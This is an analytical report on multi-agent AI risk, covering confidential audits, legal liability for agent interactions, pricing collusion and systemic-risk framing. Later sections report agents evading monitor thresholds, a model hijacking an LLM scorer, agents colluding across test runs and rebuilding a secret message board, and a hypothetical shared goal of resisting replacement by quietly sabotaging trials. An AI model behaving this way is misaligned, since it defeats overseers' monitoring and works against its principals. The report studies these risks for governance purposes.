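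The parties to an audit also have to trust the chip maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, which makes results harder to fake but also makes secrets easier to steal. Suppose each of two systems has an independent 2% chance of being compromised. An attacker would have to control both to make them agree on a false result, and the chance that both are compromised is 0.04%. But controlling either one would be enough to leak the weights, and the chance that at least one is compromised is almost 4%, up from 2% with a single system.

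Outside reviews don't always cover the hardware. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, a confidential inference system, but the review excluded the underlying AMD-based platform.

Model size is a more immediate obstacle. At one byte per parameter, two models with a trillion parameters each would need about 2,000 GB for their weights alone, enough to fill 25 chips like the 80 GB one in the Gemini pilots. NVIDIA's newer systems can link up to eight chips with encrypted connections. For larger models, each developer could use its own group of machines, and the two groups could check each other's attestations and exchange encrypted messages. Each developer's weights would then stay on its own premises, but copies of the auditor's tests would be there too, exposed to anyone on site who could physically attack the hardware.

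Developers also can't judge whether secret tests are fair. The clinic software that retired agents after five empty replies shows how much a hidden rule could affect a score. The auditor could let a neutral expert examine the tests, or publish a random tenth of them afterwards. The hashes would prove that the auditor hadn't swapped the published tests for fairer ones.

### Would a trusted auditor do as well?

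A human auditor under a legal agreement could avoid much of this engineering. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the US institute signed testing agreements with both companies in 2024. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) acknowledges that contracts and promises not to log prompts have long kept outside tests confidential. An auditor can also follow up an unexpected result, while an enclave runs only code the parties approved.

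For tests that need only the models' outputs, the legal agreement is probably a better choice than an enclave. Enclaves still require lawyers, and Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Enclaves are also expensive to develop. Good Ventures lists a grant of $10.9 million over two years for OpenMined's work on enclave evaluations.

The case for an enclave is stronger when the auditor needs to inspect the internals of both models at once. Few developers would let their weights leave their own servers under a contract alone, because penalties for a leak can't undo it. An enclave also produces a record that an insurer or a court can check later without relying entirely on the auditor's word.

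## Who pays when two companies' agents cause harm together

Even when a court has a reliable record of what two agents did, it still has to decide who bears the loss, and that decision is hardest when neither agent broke a rule.

Suppose a small repair firm uses a purchasing agent that an app company built on developer A's model. The firm normally buys 50 laptop batteries a month. It tells the agent to order further ahead when supplies run short and sets a $120,000 spending limit. A wholesaler sells through an agent that a software company built on developer B's model. That agent has instructions to tell customers truthfully how much stock remains after pending orders.

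One night, the purchasing agent enters a draft order for 100 batteries on an online marketplace. The draft counts as a pending order, so the sales agent reports less stock. The purchasing agent treats the lower figure as a sign of shortage and doubles its draft, and the reported stock drops again. After five rounds, the draft reaches the spending limit and the purchasing agent confirms it. The repair firm has now bought 3,000 batteries at $40 each. That is five years' supply, and batteries lose capacity in storage. The firm can resell them for only $30,000, so it loses $90,000.

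### Is the order binding?

The repair firm could avoid most of the loss if it could cancel the order. In the US, it would struggle to escape the contract by arguing that no person agreed to it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if nobody reviews what they do. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly protects contracts made by electronic agents, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The uniform act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's program, but here the firm's own agent placed the order. Baronchelli finds the same principle in Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that a representative acting with authority binds whoever granted it.

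The firm could instead argue that it made a mistake. The closest precedent is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), in which trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market rate.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, continually placing buy and sell orders so that others could trade. Its program set these orders using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, so it lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. Quoine had also switched off the alert that should have reported the fault.

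Over the next six days, orders to trade ether for bitcoin gradually disappeared from the exchange. On 19 April, the exchange's software wrongly calculated that two customers could no longer cover the ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2, a trading company, had programmed its software to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each if there were too few orders to calculate a price from. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, far more bitcoin than the two customers had.

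Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although under its terms a filled order was irreversible. B2C2 sued. Quoine relied on a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the warning was not part of the contract. Quoine's main defence was that its customers had traded by mistake.

Under Singapore law, a mistake makes a contract void if it concerns a fundamental term and the other party actually knew about it. If the other party should have known about the mistake but didn't, the court can set the contract aside only if that party also acted unconscionably. Both rules require the court to examine someone's state of mind, but nobody at either company knew about the trades when they happened.

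The majority looked to the programmer, Maxime Boonen, because B2C2's software was deterministic. The software always gave the same output for the same input, so its behaviour reflected his decisions. The court asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the price, and whether he had set out to exploit such a mistake. It also considered anything he or B2C2 had learned between the programming and the trades.

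Boonen had first chosen a much higher price, then cut it to 50 and later to 10. He knew the exchange might run out of orders, but thought a sale at 10 was unlikely. He mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority found that he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to know of the customers' mistake. It also held that the mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract, since both programs had traded at the prices their rules produced. B2C2 won on breach of contract but lost its claim that Quoine held the bitcoin in trust for it.

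One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. At 6.15 on the morning after the trades, B2C2 had emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought this showed that any human trader would have recognised the error at once. In his view, a court should ask what B2C2 would have thought if it had seen the trades as they happened, and should let the customers cancel the trades if the mistake was fundamental and cancelling would harm no third party.

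The battery order would probably be binding under the majority's approach. The repair firm was mistaken about the supply of batteries, not about the price or quantity, and nobody built the sales agent to exploit such mistakes. The firm would have a better chance under Mance's approach, but an unusually large order is less obviously a mistake than a price 250 times too high.

It is unclear how courts would apply the majority's test to a language model, because no programmer decides in advance what it will offer. Developer B's engineers may never have heard of the wholesaler, and the software company wrote instructions without knowing exactly what the model would do with them. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for computers that might be said to have "a mind of [their] own". The court also considered what people learn later, which may be more useful here. If the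 wholesaler's staff had seen the same spiral in last month's logs and left the agent running to profit from it, the repair firm would have a much stronger case.

### Seven possible defendants

If the order stands, the firm can try to get six other parties to share the loss, though its own carelessness could reduce what it recovers.

| Party | Possible fault | Could it have foreseen a runaway order? |
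|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Its model ordered 60 months' supply without asking anyone | Yes in general, but perhaps not with this sales agent |
| App company | It set no limit based on past orders | Yes |
| Repair firm | It allowed its agent to spend $120,000 | Yes, though it may have relied on the app company |
| Developer B | Probably none | Unlikely |
| Software company | It counted unconfirmed drafts as orders | Yes, if it expected customers to use agents |
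| Wholesaler | It accepted a huge order from a small customer without checking | Yes |
| Marketplace | It did not pause unusual orders | Yes, if it kept order histories |

Courts usually start with causation, asking whether the loss would have happened without a party's conduct. This rules out very few of the seven parties, because a limit set by the app company, a phone call from the wholesaler or a pause by the marketplace could each have prevented the loss. The test is more useful when applied to the developers. An expert could rerun the exchange with other models in place of B's. If nine out of ten models produce the same spiral, the choice of B's model made little difference.

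A company can be negligent even if it couldn't have foreseen exactly how its agent would interact with another company's, because generally only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs drove each other's prices to extremes, so a company can't easily claim now that nobody could have imagined such an interaction.

Fault depends on what precautions were reasonable. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost B is less than the expected loss it would prevent:

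B < P × L

Suppose a customer's agent has a 0.5% chance each year of placing a runaway order that loses $90,000. The expected loss is $450 per customer per year. A cap on unusual orders might cost $100 per customer to set up, so the app company should have added one. A $20,000 joint test with the wholesaler's agent would not be worthwhile for one customer. But if the app company had 1,000 similar customers and the test would have prevented all their runaway orders, the test would save an expected $450,000 a year, and skipping it would look careless.

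Even a careless defendant might not have to pay. US courts generally don't let a business recover purely financial losses through a negligence or product claim, so it has to rely on its contracts, which often exclude liability. Quoine's terms made users responsible for their dealings with one another, and the company lost only because it had broken its own promise not to reverse trades.

### Rules for several defendants

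Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one of the parties responsible for it. This protects the repair firm if, for example, the software company is bankrupt. The party that pays can then seek contributions from the others. But the rule only applies to parties that are already liable, so it doesn't help the victim if neither side was at fault.

Alternative liability applies when it is uncertain who caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired towards a companion, and a shotgun pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. The state's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the shot wasn't his, and held both liable because neither could. The battery case is almost the reverse, because both agents contributed to the loss but their companies may not have been careless. The *Summers*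 rule fits better if two companies' agents both handle a customer's address carelessly, a fraudster gets it, and the customer can't tell which agent leaked it.

Market-share liability extends this idea to a whole industry. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't identify the one responsible. The same court let her sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its sales unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

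This might help someone who can't identify the model behind an agent, but models differ, while DES was essentially the same drug whoever made it. This approach also works badly for interaction effects. Suppose developers A, B and C have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, and harm arises only when A's model deals with B's. Developer C would pay $18,000 of a $90,000 loss unless it could prove that its model was not involved.

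Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, but in product cases normally still has to prove a defect. Neither agent in the battery case seems defective when tested alone. A few activities, such as blasting with explosives, carry strict liability even without a defect. A legislature could add certain dealings between agents to that list, but courts are unlikely to treat ordering batteries as similarly dangerous.

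### Dividing the loss

When several parties have to pay, a court or arbitrator must divide the damages among them. Courts often do this by degree of blame, which is difficult if nobody did anything obviously wrong. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, instead assigns each party a share equal to its average marginal contribution to the loss.

Let v(S) be the expected loss if the parties in group S act as they did and everyone else takes a specified precaution. For the buyer's side, the precaution is a cap on unusual orders. For the seller's side, it is leaving drafts out of the stock figure. If either precaution would have prevented the loss, then v(buyer) = v(seller) = 0 and v(both) = $90,000. For two parties, the buyer's share is

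v(buyer) + ½ × [v(both) − v(buyer) − v(seller)]

Here the buyer and the seller each pay $45,000. The bracketed term is the part of the loss that neither side would have caused alone, much like the interaction effect I, and the Shapley value divides it equally. If the seller's agent would have caused a $10,000 loss even with a cautious buyer, the seller would pay $50,000 and the buyer $40,000.

The marketplace could also have paused the order. If a check for unusual orders would have caught 60% of orders like this one, it would have reduced the expected loss from $90,000 to $36,000. Each party's share is based on how much the expected loss rises when that party drops its precautions, assuming the parties drop theirs one at a time. The table covers all six possible sequences.

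| Order | Buyer | Seller | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, seller, marketplace | $0 | $36,000 | $54,000 |
| Buyer, marketplace, seller | $0 | $90,000 | $0 |
| Seller, buyer, marketplace | $36,000 | $0 | $54,000 |
| Seller, marketplace, buyer | $90,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Marketplace, buyer, seller | $0 | $90,000 | $0 |
| Marketplace, seller, buyer | $90,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Average | $36,000 | $36,000 | $18,000 |

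If the repair firm bears the buyer's entire share, it recovers $54,000 of its $90,000. If the marketplace's check would certainly have caught the order, each party's share would be $30,000. A marketplace might reasonably object to paying as much as each of the two sides that created the problem.

The method also depends on who counts as a separate party. Ignoring the marketplace, suppose the software company and developer B could each have prevented the loss. If the court counts them separately, there are three necessary parties, and each pays $30,000. The seller's side then pays $60,000 instead of $45,000, although nobody behaved differently. The court would also need good estimates of v(S), which experts could obtain by rerunning the exchange with each precaution switched on or off. The Shapley value is probably most useful as a formula that companies agree on in advance, when they can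 still settle who counts as a party and which precautions matter.

### What current product and AI laws cover

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), takes interaction between products into account. It covers products, including software, placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, developers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

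The directive covers death and injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work, so a shopper who merely paid too much for a laptop couldn't claim. The repair firm couldn't claim either, because only natural persons can.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive could help a shopper if her agent and a photo storage company's agent misunderstood each other and deleted her family pictures. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. An agent that works well alone could therefore still be defective if its maker should have expected it to deal with other agents. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link once the shopper has shown that it is likely. If both companies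 are liable, she can hold either one responsible for the full amount, and neither can exclude its liability to her by contract.

A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is objective, so it isn't enough that the maker didn't know. Any developer can pay for access to a rival's model and test the two together, so this defence is weak for models already on sale. It is stronger if the rival model didn't exist when the maker released its own, although the relevant period lasts as long as the maker controls its product, for example through updates.

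The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. A European Parliament committee called it premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*), and the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal. The formal notice followed on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). Claims outside the product directive therefore still depend largely on national law.

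California's *AB 316*, in effect since 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. So the app company can't blame its own agent's autonomy, but it can blame the software company for counting drafts as orders, and the software company can blame the app company for having no cap.

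### When the victims are the customers

Two sellers' agents can also harm customers by keeping prices high. A violation of Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires an agreement between separate parties, so it may be legal for agents to merely match each other's public prices. If the agents agreed on price floors in private messages, as Claude agents did in Anthropic's experiment, prosecutors would have much stronger evidence of an agreement.

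Two appeals courts have reached different conclusions about hotels that used pricing software from the same vendor. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit dismissed a claim against competing hotels because independently buying licences for the same software didn't amount to an unlawful agreement. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026. In July, the Third Circuit revived a similar claim against six Atlantic City casino-hotels, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026). The court decided only that the customers had plausibly alleged a conspiracy, not that one existed.

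California's AB 325 regulates shared pricing tools. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) reports that the law covers any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law also bans coercing others to adopt the tool's recommendations, but doesn't define coercion. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that a violation still requires conspiracy or coercion, so the law may not prohibit much that was previously legal. According to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, the law doesn't affect a company's own pricing tools.

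These rules are a poor fit for agents from different developers. If two shops rent the same model and each gives it the other's prices, a customer could at least argue that they share a pricing tool. If one shop uses developer A's model and the other uses B's, there may be no shared tool and no agreement, even if the effect on prices is the same. Baronchelli points out that nobody authorises the terms that come to prevail across thousands of deals, even though somebody authorised each deal. Rules could also go too far. A ban on responding to rivals' prices, for example, would stop shops from matching discounts. An opinion column in Mint warns that existing legal doctrine may already reach too far when applied to AI pricing agents.

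### Which rules would encourage testing?

Changing these rules would affect how much companies test their agents together. Suppose a $20,000 joint test would prevent $60,000 in expected losses. If one company would have to pay for all the losses, it should run the test. If seven companies would share them equally, each would save only about $8,600, so none would pay for the test alone. They would all gain by splitting the cost at about $2,900 each, but somebody would have to organise this. A marketplace operator is in a good position to do so because it could make contributing a condition of trading.

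**Deployer liability** puts the cost on the app company and the software company. They know how they configured their agents and can add spending caps quickly. However, they can't retrain a model that behaves badly. Many deployers also use the same few models, so they would repeat much of each other's work.

**Developer liability** gives developers A and B a reason to test their models together, and one test can benefit thousands of customers. But the developers don't know every deployer's private instructions. A developer that had to pay for any harm might forbid customers from giving its agents large budgets, which would prevent some useful purchases as well as ruinous ones. A sensible division would make developers responsible for testing common pairs of models in standard configurations, and deployers responsible for whatever they change.

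Both approaches work only if victims notice the harm and make a claim. In separate simulated runs of Anthropic's trial market, the same folding bike sold for $38 when a weaker model acted for the seller and $65 when a stronger one did. Baronchelli reports that participants with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. If only a quarter of victims claim, a company facing $60,000 in losses expects to pay $15,000, so the $20,000 test no longer saves it money.

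Compulsory insurance ensures that somebody can pay, and insurers could encourage joint testing by charging less for agents that have passed. A flat premium would discourage testing, because a company that skipped the tests would pay no more than one that ran them. A large deductible, the part of a loss that the company covers itself, would preserve some of the incentive to test.

Insurers also face the risk that many agents will fail at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $90,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims, and rarely more than 130, so it would usually owe about $9 million. If one model update causes the same spiral at every firm, it would owe $900 million. An insurer that covered both sides of common pairings would have good reason to pay for joint tests, but it might exclude such events from coverage instead.

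**Compensation funds** pay victims when nobody is liable or the liable company is bankrupt. The EU directive allows member states to use them for people harmed by defective products, preferably without public money. They would suit losses where no fault can be proved. But if every company pays the same levy, a fund gives none of them a reason to test. A levy based on the harm rates of each company's agents would be better, though somebody would have to measure those rates first.

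**Mandatory records** are needed to apply the other rules, though they don't themselves make anyone pay. Without both agents' logs, the repair firm couldn't show that counting drafts as orders caused the spiral. Crowell & Moring's *Room Rate Roulette* (2026) already advises companies to keep evidence that they set their prices independently, but some may prefer not to keep records that could hurt them. Under the EU directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, but this doesn't cover logs that the maker never kept. A legal duty to keep logs would close that gap.

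Joint test results need different treatment because a company that finds a dangerous pairing can no longer claim ignorance, which was an important part of B2C2's defence. A legislature could require companies to keep the results but stop claimants from using them as evidence of fault if the company fixed the problem or warned its trading partners before the loss occurred.

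## A distinct alignment problem or ordinary systemic risk?

Liability, insurance and compulsory records are old tools, and how well they work on interaction effects will depend on what kind of problem those effects are. Some researchers see them as a new problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. But they also look a lot like systemic risk, the danger that links between parts will cause a whole system to fail even though each part looks sound. Banks, airlines and power companies have managed that danger for decades.

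### Where the two claims disagree

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the full version of the Cooperative AI Foundation study mentioned earlier, defines alignment relative to an AI system's own principal, much as Christiano does. It notes that some writers use the word more broadly, for AI that does good in general. The narrow sense is more useful here, because agents aligned in the broad sense would be unlikely to fix prices or threaten each other, which would leave little of this section's question open.

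The claim that these interactions pose a distinct alignment problem has two parts. The first is that serious harm between agents would remain even if every developer aligned its own model in the narrow sense. The second is that reducing this harm to a tolerable level would take more alignment research, meaning work on what models aim for and how they treat other agents. The ordinary-risk claim is that limits, audits, technical standards, insurance and law can reduce the harm to that level without anyone changing the models.

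Supporters of the ordinary-risk claim can accept that some harm would remain even if every agent were aligned, just as a bank can collapse although every employee followed instructions. They disagree with supporters of the distinct-problem claim only about the remedy. One test is to consider agents that each serve their own principal faithfully and are subject to every control that works from outside the models. The problem is ordinary if the remaining harm is tolerable, and distinct if making it tolerable requires developers to change the models.

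### The case for a distinct problem

The case for a distinct alignment problem starts from the premise that agents adapt to one another and to whoever monitors them. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect advanced agents to learn to stay just under any fixed threshold, for instance by spacing out their transactions so that a circuit breaker never trips. They recommend changing the triggers and keeping them secret, as financial auditors do. The premise is probably true, but tax evaders also adapt to monitoring, so it does little by itself to distinguish the problem from ordinary systemic risk.

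Agents also communicate in open language, so nobody can list in advance what they might agree on. In one experiment, Baronchelli and his colleagues rewarded language-model agents for picking the same name as their partner. The agents settled on shared names without central direction. A population could come to prefer one name strongly even when no agent showed that preference individually, so inspecting each agent separately would not have revealed it.

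Promises in open language also need a judge that understands them. Tomašev and colleagues propose using an AI model to decide whether an agent has earned its payment, but an agent might attack that judge. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to manipulate language models, then asked it for film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When told that another model would score the reviews, it tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases, and obtained a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried when told that people would score them. The model was weak and had just been trained on descriptions of the trick, so the 4% means little, but the experiment shows that an audit by a language model depends on that model's alignment and its resistance to attack.

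A further premise is that agents may coordinate against their principals. Anderson reports that during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on one model monitoring another, and they fail if the two collude. However, in each known incident, the agents all came from a single developer.

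The best evidence across developers concerns abilities that no agent has alone. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024) that combined Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which was capable but cautious, with a version of Meta's Llama 2 that would ignore its safeguards. Each model alone produced a certain kind of vulnerable code no more than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time, because Claude could do the difficult, innocent-looking parts and Llama would do the rest. But in such an attack, a person divides up the work and intends the harm, and laws against hacking already apply to that person.

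Tomašev and colleagues take the idea much further, suggesting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that delegate to each other whatever they can't do themselves. No single company would have built it, and testing one company's agent wouldn't reveal it. This remains a hypothesis, and in early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed a collective agent.

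*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine causes it. The cause is a process, such as an economy or a war, that continues whichever agents fill its roles, so the group itself doesn't have to be an agent. Replacing one bad agent wouldn't stop the process, because another would take its place.

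Critch argues that an automated chief executive could truly serve its company's board and still not warn it and stop, because the board may have told it not to. Board meetings take time, and a company that skips them can outpace its rivals. Every board might prefer that all companies slow down, but none wants to do so alone. He therefore wants research on bargaining, fairness and transparency between AI systems, and he doesn't insist on calling it alignment research.

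Tomašev and colleagues call for alignment research on how to design markets for agents, though they describe the challenge as "more akin to system governance than single-agent value alignment". They insist that each agent must be aligned too. But much of what else they propose would be familiar to a financial regulator, including transaction taxes, deposits that an agent's owner forfeits for misconduct, insurance and audits. The disagreement over the remedy is therefore partly about terminology. They also suggest that many agents could be easier to govern than one very powerful AI, because outsiders can regulate dealings between agents more easily than a single system's hidden reasoning.

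### The case for ordinary systemic risk

Companies have never been able to see inside their trading partners, so a bank limits how much another bank may owe it and asks for collateral. Airliners carry collision-avoidance units that follow a common standard, so when two planes get too close, one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Grid operators keep enough spare capacity to survive the sudden loss of a large power station. Hammond and colleagues also borrow from finance. They mention circuit breakers, as well as smaller minimum price steps, which may give trading algorithms less reason to collude.

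Interaction effects caused failures in complex systems long before AI agents existed. The classic theory of how such systems fail is *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied nuclear plants and other hazardous technologies. He argued that some systems are so complex that small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly coupled that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. He called accidents in these systems "normal" because the design makes them likely.

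Perrow's theory gives little reason to find the word "ordinary" reassuring, though. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Critch wrote with David Krueger, points out that if AI turns the whole world into a complex, tightly coupled system, the theory predicts catastrophes by default. The paper contrasts this with research on high-reliability organisations, which suggests that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without incident. Power grids provide evidence for both views. They work nearly all the time, but in August 2003 a chain of failures cut off power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada.

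In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They recommend resilience, the ability to absorb failures and recover, as the main defence against catastrophe. They also warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make matters worse. In slides on the same work, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

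Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe the median outcome, which is a poor guide to systemic risk. If a market loses nothing in 19 years out of 20 and $10 billion in the other, the median annual loss is zero but the average is $500 million. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this wouldn't show that AI is a normal technology.

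Their view also makes insurance harder to use. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay (2025), they think estimates of AI risk lack the kind of data insurers use to set prices. An insurer could probably gather enough claims to price coverage for runaway battery orders, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Obedient agents with rival principals

Two laptop shops might use agents that do exactly what the shops want, which is to earn as much as possible. If neither agent advertises, each shop makes $50,000 a month. If only one spends $30,000 a month on advertising, its shop makes $60,000 after paying for the ads and the other makes $10,000. If both advertise, they split the customers as before and make $20,000 each. Each agent earns more for its shop by advertising, whether or not the other does, so both advertise and each shop makes $30,000 a month less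 than if neither had.

Better alignment wouldn't help, since neither agent has disobeyed or misunderstood anything. This supports the idea that aligned agents can still cause harm together. But the marketplace could end the contest today by capping each shop's advertising, without knowing which models the shops use. Hammond and colleagues see promise in agents that can read each other's code and so trust each other's promises, which might eventually let the two agents stop advertising without the marketplace's help.

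The problem is harder when no authority stands above the principals and the damage is permanent. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. An automatic threat deters an enemy because it is hard to call off, but this also makes it terrible if it starts by mistake. In 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

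Courts and insurers can't repair that kind of harm. The natural remedies are treaties and rules that keep people in charge of certain decisions, and governments had both long before language models, so this experiment supports the ordinary-risk claim as far as the remedy is concerned. But because it assumes perfect obedience, it leaves out the earlier result that agents may each accept correction alone but not together.

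### A hidden goal shared across companies

Now suppose that models from developers A and B have both acquired the goal of avoiding replacement, though nobody gave it to them. Their agents recognise each other by small habits of phrasing. Whenever a shop tries out a newer model, its suppliers' agents become slightly less helpful, so the trial gives disappointing results. All deals still stay within their spending limits, and the logs are accurate.

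Most ordinary controls rely on people wanting different things. Competition authorities, for example, catch cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses, which works because each member cares most about itself. Agents that all want the same thing have no reason to confess.

Adding more AI auditors doesn't help much either. Suppose each auditor misses a bad deal 10% of the time, independently of the others, but there is a chance c that all of them share the hidden goal and let the deal through. The chance that three auditors all miss it is

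c + (1 − c) × 0.1³

If c is zero, the auditors miss 0.1%. If c is 5%, they miss about 5.1%, and even a hundred auditors would miss at least 5%. Reducing c requires either finding out what the models are aiming for or using a different kind of auditor, such as people or simple code. People could check only a small share of the deals, and simple code would struggle to recognise deliberate unhelpfulness. So this experiment strongly supports the need for alignment research.

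But the experiment doesn't support the other part of the distinctness claim. The agents are working against their own principals, so the individual models aren't aligned. If developers A and B had aligned their models, there would be no conspiracy. This is the familiar alignment problem, made worse because many companies have it at once.

Only a harmful goal that belongs to the group and to none of its members would fully support the claim that this is a distinct alignment problem. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network that together shift users' politics, although each one only filters unwanted posts or tries to keep people interested. Baronchelli's name-picking agents come closest to a real example, but a preference for a name is harmless. Even if the preference were harmful, the remedy might lie outside the models. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) note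 in *Agentic Microphysics* that a platform's designers choose who can message whom, what each agent sees and in what order agents act. They cite work in which telling agents not to collude could fail, while external enforcement reduced collusion.

Anderson argues that AI models could come to share a hidden goal, because agents with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit others and attempts to remove rogue groups will leave the most persistent ones. When OpenAI cleared its agents' secret message board without realizing what it was, the agents eventually rebuilt it, but their plans never went beyond getting the answers to their test. Anderson also expects accounts of the incident to enter future training data. If several developers train on them, their models could pick up similar habits without ever interacting.

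### The same system at human speed

Finally, if clerks with the same instructions and authority replaced the agents in the battery order and exchanged one message a day, the order would still double with each round, but the managers would have several days to notice. Other failures would still occur with people in place of agents, since two clerks can disagree about what "deadline" means and two shopkeepers can match each other's prices.

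If a loss starts at L₀ and grows by a factor g in every round, agents complete v rounds an hour, and somebody stops them after t hours, the loss reaches

L₀ × g^(vt)

Suppose the initial loss L₀ is $100 and the growth factor g is 1.001, so that each round adds 0.1%. After a day, clerks who complete one round would have lost $100.10. Agents that complete a round every ten seconds would have lost more than $560,000, unless they reached a spending limit first. If a marketplace limited the agents to one round an hour, they would lose $102.43. Such a speed limit is an ordinary control, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest a gentler one, a tiny tax on each interaction.

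The number of agents matters as well as speed. Hammond and colleagues observe that many social arrangements work only because people are limited in number and ability. A shop might promise to refund the difference if a laptop's price falls within a month. If it sells 10,000 laptops and owes each buyer $15 on average, the promise costs $3,000 when only 2% of buyers claim and $150,000 when every buyer has an agent that claims automatically. The shop can withdraw the promise, but a court can't turn claims away so easily if it suddenly receives fifty times as many.

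Clerks also have consciences and fear prison. A clerk who handles part of a fraud may wonder what it is for and tell someone. The law can deter a clerk directly but can reach an agent only through the companies responsible for it.

Critch and Krueger imagine that ten years from now, half of humanity can suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, or pollution and struggles for power might get out of hand before anyone could respond. To the fast thinkers, a two-year court case would seem to last 2,000 years. This would not be a failure of AI alignment, but ordinary institutions might not survive it. The thought experiment therefore favours treating the problem as ordinary systemic risk, but it also gives good reason to doubt that the usual tools will always be fast enough.

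### Capability, speed and who should act

On a mixed view, both claims can be right, but about different agents. Ordinary tools work if people can slow the agents down or stop them quickly, which keeps vt small, and if auditors understand what they are checking and don't share the agents' goals. Greater capability undermines both conditions, because agents that hide their actions well increase t, and people who can't follow what the agents are doing have to rely on other models as auditors. A shop's bargaining agent with a $600 limit poses an ordinary risk, whereas a network of agents that can outwit its auditors would pose an alignment problem, even if every member had passed its own developer's tests.

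This fits the three experiments better than either claim alone, but nobody knows where the boundary lies, and institutions may cross it before they notice. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence that institutions can adapt. Governments signed it in 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Tomašev and colleagues worry that if standard protocols make agents very easy to connect, the network could grow faster than its safeguards.

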